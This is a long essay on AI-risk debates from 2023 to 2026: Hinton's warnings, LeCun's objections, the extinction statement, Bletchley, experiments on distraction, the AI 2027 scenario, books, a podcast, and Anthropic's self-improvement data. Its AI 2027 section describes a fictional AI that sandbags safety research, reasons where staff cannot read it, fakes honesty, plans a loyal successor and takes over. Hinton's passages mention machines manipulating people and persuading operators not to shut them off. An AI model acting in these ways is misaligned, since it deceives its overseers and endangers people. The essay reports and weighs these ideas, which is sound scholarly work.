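The March 2023 figures come from the CBS interview that the University of Toronto reported. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* quotes the longer figures he gave the *New York Times*. Hinton gave both earlier estimates from memory, but in 2015 he had told Khatchadourian, for the *New Yorker* article about Bostrom, that he expected AI no sooner than 2070. That was at least 55 years away, slightly longer than he later remembered, so he probably did not exaggerate how much his view had changed.

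PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, called Hinton's 2025 estimate a significant acceleration, though its latest date was 2044, compared with 2043 in his earlier estimate. The earlier estimate was for general-purpose AI, and the 2025 one was for superintelligence. If superintelligence is harder to build, Hinton did shorten his timeline, but the two interviews don't give enough information to tell by how much.

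Hinton already feared AI in 2015. In the same article from that year, he said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people, and doubted that less intelligent beings could control more intelligent ones. By 2023 he had changed his estimate of when the danger would arrive and his opinion of how digital minds compare with brains.

### How digital copies share what they learn

Hinton had long assumed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, and that making them more like brains would improve them. In 2023 he came to think that the models might already have a better way of learning than brains do, because many copies of one network can pool what they learn.

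R&D World quotes Hinton's explanation, from a later talk, of how copies of a network share what they learn. Developers make two identical copies and show each a different piece of data. The training program works out how every connection in each copy should change, averages the two sets of changes, and applies the result to both. Suppose one connection has a strength of 0.50. Training on a page of chemistry would raise it by 0.04, and training on a page of a court judgment would lower it by 0.02. The average is a rise of 0.01, so the connection becomes 0.51 in both copies. After the program updates every other connection the same way, the copies are still identical, and each has learned from both pages. With thousands of copies, the system can take in thousands of times as much data as one copy could.

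People can't share knowledge this way, because no two brains have the same wiring. In MIT Sloan's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton said it would take him a long time to teach somebody quantum mechanics by talking. He told the BBC that the copies were like 10,000 people who all automatically knew whatever one of them learned. Good had made a similar point in 1962, that machines could communicate faster than a human committee, but Hinton was describing a method developers already used.

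Hinton's comparison with 10,000 people slightly overstates what the chatbots of 2023 could do. During training, copies of a model shared what they learned, but after release their connections stayed fixed until the developers trained the model again. A copy talking to somebody in Lagos could not use what another copy had learned in a conversation in Leeds.

Pooling also explains the models' breadth of knowledge better than it explains their intelligence. Hinton said that GPT-4 knew far more than any person but reasoned less well. He was impressed that such models, with far fewer connections than a brain, know perhaps a thousand times as much as a person, and he took this as a sign that their learning method might be better. But the models had read vastly more than anyone could in a lifetime, so their knowledge doesn't show that they learn more from each page. Marcus had complained in 2018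 that deep learning needs far more data than people do, and pooling makes that need easier to meet without removing it. Whether machines learn efficiently or just read far more than people do may not matter much, though, for what they will be able to do.

Hinton repeated Bostrom's point that gaining power helps with almost any other goal. He added that machines that had read every novel and all of Machiavelli would be good at manipulating people, and so could get their way without any physical action. He thought humanity might, at worst, be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". His warning does not depend on Good's loop, because machines could become cleverer than people through ordinary human engineering and still take control.

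Hinton had no remedy. The *New York Times* quoted him as saying that scientists should not scale AI up further until they knew whether they could control it. But he told the BBC that development should not stop, because the short-term benefits were larger than the risks and China would take the lead if America paused. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless he meant the first as a wish and the second as a prediction of what countries would do.

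### LeCun, Bengio and Ng

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought the other two were wrong. He told reporters in Paris in June 2023 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "preposterously ridiculous", according to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. (The chief executives in the title were 119 people at a Yale event, 42 per cent of whom thought AI could destroy humanity within ten years.)

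LeCun accepted that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he thought this was many years away. He said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable, partly by studying failures, which works as long as the failures are small enough to survive. If Bostrom is right, a planning machine, unlike a turbojet, might also have a reason to hide faults from its engineers.

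He also said that AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that if people found a design unsafe they would just not build it. The switch gives some protection against a machine that malfunctions, but much less against one that can persuade its operators to leave it on, which is the case that worried Hinton. People may well build an unsafe machine if they expect a rival to build it first.

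LeCun's technical argument was better. According to Citi Newsroom, he said that most human knowledge has nothing to do with language, so a system trained on text misses it. Such a system could pass the American bar exam but could not load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old learns to do in ten minutes. He concluded that these systems lacked something big needed to match even a dog's intelligence. That was a good reason in 2023 to doubt that chatbots were close to general human ability. It bears less on the last-invention claim, because a machine could be unable to load a dishwasher and still be very good at designing software.

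Bengio and LeCun disagreed about the danger of AI but hardly at all about when it would reach human level. Business Insider quotes Bengio as agreeing "completely" with LeCun that this could take from a few years to a few decades. Bengio thought the uncertainty was too large and the stakes too high to be relaxed about that range, while LeCun trusted engineers to use the time well.

By the autumn, the argument had moved on to motives. VentureBeat reported that Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of lying about the risks to bring in regulations that would crush smaller competitors and freely available models. LeCun thought some of the company leaders were sincerely worried but mistaken, and would not call it lying. He had an interest too, since his employer, Meta, was giving its models away and strict rules could have stopped that. Ng's theory does not fit Hinton well, because Hinton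 had left a large technology company before he campaigned.

### One sentence about extinction

By then the heads of the companies had also signed a warning. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, announced the one-sentence statement in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May. It called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice concern about the worst risks, and a short statement might make it easier.

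CIO Dive counted more than 300 signatories at the launch. They included Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed.

The statement gives no date, no probability and no account of how extinction would come about. A signatory might expect an intelligence explosion, or fear that somebody would use AI to design a virus. A signatory could also think extinction very unlikely. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million deaths on average, which is enough to make it a priority for many people if there is good reason to put the chance that high. The statement therefore shows that many leading researchers took the risk seriously, but not that they accepted the last-invention claim, and it can't be compared with a dated forecast like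 Hinton's.

The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and Altman had already told an interviewer that the bad outcome was "lights-out for all of us". This is a fair reason to give the executives' signatures less weight than the professors', but marketing can't explain why professors with nothing to sell signed, including some who study pandemics and nuclear weapons.

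### Bletchley Park

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where Good and Turing had worked on German codes during the Second World War. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023).

The governments agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as special concerns, and they recognised that systems might not follow human intentions. They did not mention extinction, superintelligence or machines that improve themselves. They promised little beyond studying the risks together and meeting again.

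The declaration is the furthest from Good's claim of all the texts of 2023, which is probably why so many governments could accept it. Alongside it, Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, and Bengio led an international report on the science, as a minister told the UK Parliament. Eleven years earlier, academics at Cambridge had announced plans for a small research centre on the same subject.

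### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many researchers who study the harm AI already does were dismayed by these warnings. The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of language models, and the paper's four authors objected at once. One of them, Mitchell, said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". In a joint reply published by the DAIR Institute, they supported some of the letter's proposals, such as marking AI-generated images, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

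Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford responded to Hinton by writing that the danger was "real and here now". Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) wanted people to recognise when someone was presenting science fiction as science, and thought that dwelling on imagined risks did a disservice to the people AI was already affecting. The version published by the Oxford Internet Institute gave the example of a medium-sized data centre that uses an estimated 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling. ELLIS Alicante, in Spain, made the same plea in *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks rather than speculating about its potential* (2023).

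In June 2023, the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that doomsday talk could do damage in two ways. If governments believe that AI will be all-powerful, they will race to have it first, which would bring investment to technology companies and weaken the case for regulating them. The talk also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

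Brauner and Chan replied in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that people can discuss both kinds of harm, and that work on today's problems could help prevent the larger ones. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested whether, in practice, people who hear about extinction care less about bias or lost jobs.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real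 headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read the extinction headlines should have rated these harms lower than the control group did.

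The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four could look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. In the larger third experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.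 The lower rating in the second experiment was probably due to chance, though a small effect of this kind could still exist.

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, in which one worry pushes out another in a reader's mind. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a year of front-page coverage, because each participant read only five headlines, and by 2024 most people in the control group must already have heard about AI and extinction. The rating scales also let participants say they were very worried about everything, whereas a minister with one bill to pass or a foundation with one grant to give has to choose.

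Most of the critics were talking about such choices. Mitchell objected to whose priorities the letter promoted, and the *Nature* editorial was about investment, regulation and who gets heard. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

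The events of 2023 partly support both sides. Members of the European Parliament approved draft rules for AI in June, two weeks after the extinction statement, so the warnings did not stop them from regulating. The governments at Bletchley included bias, privacy and fairness in their declaration, but their joint agenda was about the most advanced models. *Nature*'s point about racing has the best historical support, since the founders of OpenAI had read *Superintelligence* and responded by starting another laboratory. Surveys of newspaper readers can't test that point, because it concerns the few people who can afford to build the machines.

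## Scenarios, books and a podcast called The Last Invention, 2025

The 2023 extinction statement did not explain how AI could wipe people out. Over the next two years, several writers published accounts with dates and characters, which let readers object to a particular month or step.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known forerunner, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. He extended the trends in computing power and training methods that had led from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and thought it plausible that AI models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. A company could then run millions of copies, which might fit a decade of progress in training methods into a year. He began the chapter on this acceleration with a quotation from Good. But he thought researchers could probably control such machines, and much of the essay is about keeping the technology from China.

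### *AI 2027* step by step

In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) told a similar story month by month, with one ending in which everyone dies. Daniel Kokotajlo had also worked at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. US Vice-President JD Vance said in a *New York Times* interview in May that he had read it.

The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which trains each AI system largely to speed up research on the next. In the table, a speed of 3 means OpenBrain improves its training methods as much in one month as it would in three months without AI.

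| Date in the story | System | Speed of research on methods | What OpenBrain's researchers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Direct the work and hand over programming tasks |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Each manage a team of AI systems |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Choose what to study, but no longer program |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 | Mostly have nothing useful to add |
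| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Barely follow what is happening |

In AI 2027, the first gains come from automated programming. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up thirty times, or 1.5 million at normal speed. Methods improve only four times as fast, because programming is just one part of research. AI 2027 therefore allows for diminishing returns, which Good's argument left out.

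To get from 4 to 50, the machines need what the story calls research taste, or good judgement about which experiments to run. OpenBrain gives thousands of copies a set of computers and a research problem, and rewards impressive results. The explosion is most open to doubt at this step because a research idea, unlike a game of Go, can take months to prove good or bad. The scenario mentions this difficulty and has OpenBrain overcome it by August.

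Computing power also limits OpenBrain's progress. According to *AI 2027*, about half of AI progress comes from better methods and half from more computing power, and the machines speed up only the improvement of methods. In June, methods improve ten times as fast as usual while computing power grows at its normal rate, so overall progress is about 5.5 times as fast as usual, the average of 10 and 1.

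In the story, a superhuman programmer appears in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August, a vastly superhuman one in November and superintelligence in December. The gaps shrink from five months to three and then to one, as they would in an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows whether these steps are equally large, so the shrinking gaps could partly reflect the choice of milestones. Kokotajlo and his colleagues dated each step by estimating how long it would take human researchers and then adjusting for help from AI. A step that would take people five years takes three months at twenty times the speed. The human time and the speedup are both informed guesses, and the forecasters thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold five times more slowly.

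They also accept that the process must eventually stop. If ordinary research would reach a limit after five to ten years, research a hundred times faster would reach it in 18 to 37 days.

### How OpenBrain loses control

OpenBrain's training mostly rewards its systems for completing difficult tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but only on questions where someone can check the answer. On other questions, a convincing false report earns the same score as a truthful one, so the systems learn to appear honest.

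Agent-3 also stops reasoning in English. This makes it more capable, but OpenBrain's staff can no longer read its reasoning. A word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits of information, because 2¹⁷ is a little over 100,000. A network's internal state contains thousands of numbers, and a system that passes that state back to itself can carry over a thousand times as much information from one step to the next.

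By September, Agent-4 does most of OpenBrain's research and runs its cybersecurity. Copies of Agent-3, a weaker system, check Agent-4's work. Agent-4 plans to build a successor that will serve Agent-4's aims instead of OpenBrain's. The staff become suspicious when they find that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves some of its safety research, as if it had been doing the work badly on purpose. Other tests suggest that it often processes ideas about deception and takeover. None of this is proof, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind, so OpenBrain and the government have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to stop using their best system.

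The story then splits. In the slowdown ending, they shut Agent-4 down. In the race ending, they keep going, and in mid-2030 an AI system releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities.

*My response to AI 2027* (2025) disputes the last step. The scenario gives the attacker technology far beyond today's, but the response points out that the defenders would have advanced technology too. This objection is fair if the defenders have AI systems they can trust, but much weaker if the system protecting their computers is the attacker, as Agent-4 could be by the time anyone suspected it.

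The scenario's outcome depends more on whether AI systems reason in plain English than on the weapons. When the scenario came out, no leading company was known to have abandoned such reasoning. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote that if AI systems still reason in readable sentences when they automate research, people will spot bad aims much more easily and the story becomes "importantly different and more optimistic". So even a very fast intelligence explosion would not by itself lead to a takeover.

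In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, argues that the race ending is the only realistic one and that the slowdown ending requires several miracles. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, corrected a different assumption in a sequel, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). The original put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but by early 2026 several companies were competing closely for the lead, so the sequel puts two rivals only a month behind. That makes a pause harder, because the leading company would lose its lead after pausing for a month.

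Many readers took the title as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 was the most likely year in their forecast, but that their median dates were somewhat later. (If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and spreads the rest over the following decades, 2027 can be the most likely year even though a later date is more likely overall.) In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland accepted that the story's details make it less likely to come true, but thought they gave people something specific to argue with.

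### GPT-5 disappoints

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, four months after the scenario. Sam Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a doctorate. Users soon posted pictures of its mistakes, including maps with misspelled labels and wrong counts of the letters in words. Many were also upset that OpenAI had withdrawn an older model they liked, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Gary Marcus called GPT-5 overhyped, and commentators asked whether progress had stalled.

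GPT-5's name had led people to expect an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But OpenAI had released several stronger models since GPT-4, so GPT-5 could be far better than GPT-4 and still only a little better than what people were already using. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, found that GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person over two hours. No earlier model it had tested could do that with tasks as long. Altman had oversold the product, but AI research had not stalled, and later models are much more capable.

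Kokotajlo and his colleagues had already pushed back their median date for a superhuman programmer by a year and a half in July, so GPT-5 did not cause the change.

### Two books and a call for a ban

Two books predicting disaster came out on 16 September 2025. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, does not depend on dates. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them, since engineers understand the training program but not the billions of numbers it produces. A system trained to succeed can therefore end up with aims nobody chose. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, though people later invented contraception. As Yudkowsky had in 2010, they expect such a machine to use up resources that people need to live. They also expect it to win any conflict, so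 engineers could not learn from the first failure. They want governments to agree to stop the research and monitor the computer chips it needs.

The comparison with evolution is flawed because developers can test a system and train it again, whereas evolution had no way to detect that people had started using contraception and correct for it. Testing helps less if a system behaves well until it is strong enough to resist, as Bostrom had argued. Even so, a machine could have somewhat mistaken aims that nobody chose and still leave people alone, so Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that almost *any* mistake would be fatal in a powerful enough machine. Their argument supports serious alarm better than it supports the title's certainty that everyone will die.

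Like Hinton's warning, it does not depend on an intelligence explosion. James Barrat called his new book *The Intelligence Explosion*, and the title of his 2013 book came from the idea of a last invention. The new book covers a wider range of subjects, including generative AI's current effects on people. A reader could share his worries about existing products and still doubt that machines will soon improve themselves.

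El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, correctly traces both *AI 2027* and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares to Good and Bostrom. He is less fair in saying that both assert superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. *AI 2027* includes an ending in which people stay in control, and Yudkowsky and Soares say what will happen *if* somebody builds superintelligence.

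In October the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon signed it. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had all signed the extinction statement, did not.

The new statement improves on the 2023 pause letter by naming the technology to be banned and by setting conditions instead of a six-month deadline. However, it is harder to apply, because a regulator can look up how much computing power a company used but cannot tell in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, only nine months separate a superhuman programmer from superintelligence, so a ban that applied only to the final system would come too late. The signatories would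 need to agree on an earlier stopping point, and they did not name one.

### The podcast

Longview's *The Last Invention* is a documentary podcast that began on 2 October 2025 and had thirteen episodes by April 2026. Andy Mills and Matthew Boll, who worked together on *The Witch Trials of J.K. Rowling*, run Longview. The company describes itself as politically independent and says that understanding why people disagree is often more valuable than picking sides.

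The main series lasts about seven hours over eight episodes. It opens with a tip about a supposed conspiracy in Silicon Valley, which leads the reporters to the race to build AGI and the people who want to speed it up, stop it or prepare for it. The next four episodes cover the history from Alan Turing in 1951 to the founding of OpenAI and the months after ChatGPT's release, including the years when computers won at games and few people believed in neural networks. Hinton and Bengio take part.

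The fourth episode, "Speedrun", describes how Musk, Altman and Amodei warned of superintelligence and then raced to build it, each believing he would do it more safely than the others. It presents Vinge's argument about competition through the lives of three businessmen, which makes the argument easier to follow. The podcast's history is less reliable on Turing. The notes to the second episode describe his test as a way to alert people when machines were getting close to human intelligence, but Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the vague question of whether machines can think, not as an alarm.

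The podcast's title comes from Good, but the episode notes do not name him. The series introduces AI as "what may be humanity's last invention", which omits Good's word "need" and his condition that the machine be docile. The notes to *Destroy All Robots…Before They Destroy US*, a conversation with Mills on The Fifth Column, describe the last invention as "a new species". This is closer to Samuel Butler's idea in 1863 that people were creating their own replacements than to the machine Good imagined, which would work for people.

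The sixth, seventh and eighth episodes each present a camp:

- The "doomers", including Nate Soares and the AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy, want to stop superintelligence before anyone builds it.
- The "scouts", including the philosopher William MacAskill and the game theorist Liv Boeree, look for a narrow path between enormous benefits and permanent loss.
- The "accelerationists", including the investor Reid Hoffman and the physicist Guillaume Verdon, think faster development is a moral duty.

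This arrangement helps listeners who have heard only that "experts disagree", because it shows that they disagree about what to do. But someone who doubts that AGI is coming soon does not fit any of the three camps. A few critics appear earlier, such as Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, but the sceptics did not get an episode until 20 February 2026, three months after the accelerationists got theirs. That episode is the longest in the series, at 76 minutes.

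That episode also divides the sceptics into three groups. Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster, represents the view that AI is a con by the technology industry. Gary Marcus represents the view that language models can't reach AGI without new ideas. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks AI is powerful but that people and institutions will take it up slowly.

Zitron's objection is mainly about business, and a company can lose a fortune on a technology that works, as many early railway investors did. Marcus's is about the method, so somebody could accept it and still be a doomer who expects researchers to find the missing ideas and build something deadly. Only Narayanan gives a different account of what happens once the machines are very capable.

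The podcast's reach is hard to judge. Longview's page on Apple Podcasts showed an average of 4.8 out of 5 from 1,155 ratings in early June 2026. People who rate a podcast usually like it, and the figures do not show how many others listened or whether anyone changed their mind.

In April 2026 the podcast released an interview with Daniel Moreno-Gama, a Texas man whom the San Francisco district attorney had charged with two counts of attempted murder over an incendiary device thrown at a house. The US Department of Justice had brought separate charges over an attack on an AI company and its chief executive. None of the charges had been tested in court when the episode came out.

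### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor set out their alternative in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay from April 2025. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". They separate inventing an AI method, building products from it and getting people to use them, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. American factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first had to rebuild them around small motors instead of one central steam engine. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system likewise has to test it, retrain its staff and work out who is responsible for mistakes.

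Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish intelligence from power. People have much the same brains as their ancestors of 50,000 years ago but are far more powerful, because they have better tools and institutions. A more intelligent machine would therefore face people equipped with computers, laws and other AI systems. Kapoor and Narayanan expect much future work to consist of supervising machines, and they want companies to use ordinary safeguards such as restricted permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. They would rather make society resilient than restrict AI to a few trusted parties, because those parties would become dangerously powerful and a single failure among them could affect everybody.

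This is a strong argument about the economy, but it mostly doesn't apply to *AI 2027*. OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself and uses them for research on its own computers, so it doesn't need hospitals or factories to adopt Agent-3. The slow stages that Kapoor and Narayanan describe come after the loop that worries Kokotajlo. Kapoor and Narayanan can reply that a machine trained inside one company would know too little about the world to dominate it, just as self-driving cars needed years on real roads. That is persuasive for medicine or politics, but much less so for AI research, which mostly happens on computers.

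Their point about safeguards applies directly to the fictional company OpenBrain, which loses control partly because it puts Agent-4 in charge of cybersecurity. No careful company should do that, but companies in a race may not be careful, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed that ordinary safeguards can fail at real companies too.

In November 2025, members of both teams wrote an article together about what they agreed on. They accepted that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a very strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. Their main disagreement is therefore about whether it will arrive soon, which nobody can determine from the history of electricity.

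### Who gains from the prediction?

Other critics looked first at the people making the claim. In a 2025 chapter on AGI as mythology, the AI Now Institute called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It gives the example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate harm from data centres, arguing that people won't cooperate to stop climate change and that AGI has the best chance of solving it. People can use an undefined future machine this way to justify almost any present expense. The promise of AGI also keeps money flowing to the few companies that can afford the computers. The institute thinks warnings of extinction help those companies too, as critics had said in 2023.

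The institute also worries about whose expertise is trusted. When people believe AGI will soon transform medicine, they start to see AI engineers as the experts on hospitals and nurses as having no part in shaping the change. The chapter mentions researchers who announced that an automated laboratory had made more than forty new materials; two chemists later found systematic errors in the work. The example shows why a field's own specialists should check such claims, though it doesn't show that machines can't discover materials.

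*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan's December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*, extended the argument to the whole idea of inevitability. O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities in Cork, notes that experts have predicted human-level AI within about twenty years since the middle of the last century. Such a date is near enough to attract investment, as happened with pig organs, and far enough away that nobody has to answer for it. Governments also avoid rules that might hold back their own companies, and other kinds of AI get less support. If a company is building "humanity's last invention", he adds, ordinary questions about its profits seem beside the point.

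O'Sullivan's best example is Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023. The board, which existed to put humanity's interests before profit, dismissed him, saying he had not been candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, offered to hire them. Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that the talk of saving humanity gives way whenever it conflicts with money.

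He also says that this talk diverts attention from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their movements. His complaint is about what governments and universities fund, which Hoes and Gilardi did not test in their experiments.

These critics have good reason to distrust the executives. However, O'Sullivan writes that the fundamental question "isn't whether AGI is coming" but who benefits when people believe it is. Someone deciding whether to train as a programmer, or whether to ban a dangerous machine, still needs to know whether AGI is coming.

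A speaker's motive can make his testimony uninformative without making his claim less likely. Suppose a listener gives AGI within ten years a 20 per cent chance, and an executive announces that it is near. If he would say so whether or not it was true, the listener should stay at 20 per cent rather than drop to 5, because a self-interested man can also be right. Now suppose a scientist with nothing to sell says the same thing, and she would be three times as likely to say it if it were true as if it were false. Whatever the executive's motive, her testimony should raise the listener's odds from 1:4 to 3:4, a chance of about 43 per cent.

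Some of the people making the claim also acted against their own interests. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose his shares as a result. Hinton gave up a job at Google. Sceptics also have careers and book sales at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a book called *AI Snake Oil*, but that is not a reason to dismiss their paper "AI as Normal Technology".

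Both critiques contain better arguments than the one about motive. The missed dates that O'Sullivan records are a reason to doubt new predictions, whoever makes them. The AI Now Institute cites a survey in which 76 per cent of nearly five hundred AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This is evidence about the technology, but only about one route to AGI, and developers can combine larger models with new ideas.

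The charge of treating AGI as inevitable fits some speakers much better than others. An executive who says AGI is coming whatever anyone does has an obvious reason to say it. Yudkowsky, Soares and the signatories of the October statement want governments to ban superintelligence, which would be pointless if they thought nobody could stop it. O'Sullivan himself suggests international limits on the most dangerous research and requiring developers to show their systems are safe before release, so on policy he is closer to these doomers than to Altman.

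A person can also reject inevitability without doubting the technology. *On Inevitability* (2026) argues against the widespread belief that superintelligence is unavoidable, but accepts that in five years AI systems went from barely producing a sentence to committing crimes online without human help. Engineers may well be able to build a superintelligence, but somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity, and governments can regulate both.

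## AI that helps build AI, and the calls to slow down in 2026

In October 2025, the month in which Hinton and others called for a ban on superintelligence, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known programmers in the field, thought that AI could not yet do an intern's job. In the podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he expected a "decade of agents" and not a year of them. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, for instance by writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. Karpathy answered that companies did not employ agents because "they just don't work". He said that agents did not retain what people told them and were bad at using a computer.

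He admitted that his ten-year estimate was an intuition, based on about fifteen years of watching how predictions about AI turned out and on his sense that the remaining problems were hard but solvable. He also thought researchers had previously tried to build agents too early. Those attempts included programs that played Atari games and his own project at OpenAI, in which a program tried to learn to use web pages by clicking and typing. It reached a reward by chance so rarely that it had almost nothing to learn from.

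Two months later Karpathy wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" (Business Today, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he wrote about 80 per cent of his code by hand in November and left the rest to agents, but in December agents wrote about 80 per cent. In a later post, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December".

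He had changed his mind only about programming. His ten-year estimate was for an agent that could stand in for an employee, and the December agents still had no lasting memory. He also warned people to watch them "like a hawk", because they built on wrong assumptions without checking and wrote a thousand lines of code where a hundred would do. The main benefit for him was that he could take on projects he would otherwise have skipped.

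Other programmers noticed the same change. Willison traced it to two models from the end of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. He thought a small improvement had pushed the models across "an invisible capability line". In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) recalled writing his last lines of code by hand at about that time, after almost four decades of programming.

A small improvement can have such a large effect because agents carry out many steps in a row. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, suggests that the chance of a mistake at each step fell low enough for delegation to save time. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes about 37 tasks in 100. At 99.9 per cent, it finishes about 90.

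Wiblin had just finished researching a video about why people were growing more doubtful about AI when the mood reversed. He points out that the mood has swung wildly since 2021, partly for reasons unrelated to what the technology could do. AI companies have better evidence, because they can see how much of their own research AI is doing.

### Anthropic's measurements

In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which included previously unreleased company data. They reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. They wrote that Anthropic had not reached that point and might never reach it. In September the company added an index of how much of its research Claude "leads".

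| What Anthropic measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Coding is only part of research |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level by spring 2026 | Counts quantity; Anthropic calls it an overstatement of productivity |
| Staff estimates of their own output with the model Mythos Preview | About 4 times their output without AI (median of 130 people) | People tend to overestimate the benefit |
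| Success on the most open-ended programming tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months | Claude judged the results |
| Speeding up the training code for a small AI model | 3 times faster in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 | Depends on how inefficient the original code was |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Claude made the first ratings |

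All these figures come from Anthropic and concern its own product, and Fortune (2026) noted that the company was preparing to go public. Favaro and Clark do disclose most of the weaknesses themselves, some in footnotes.

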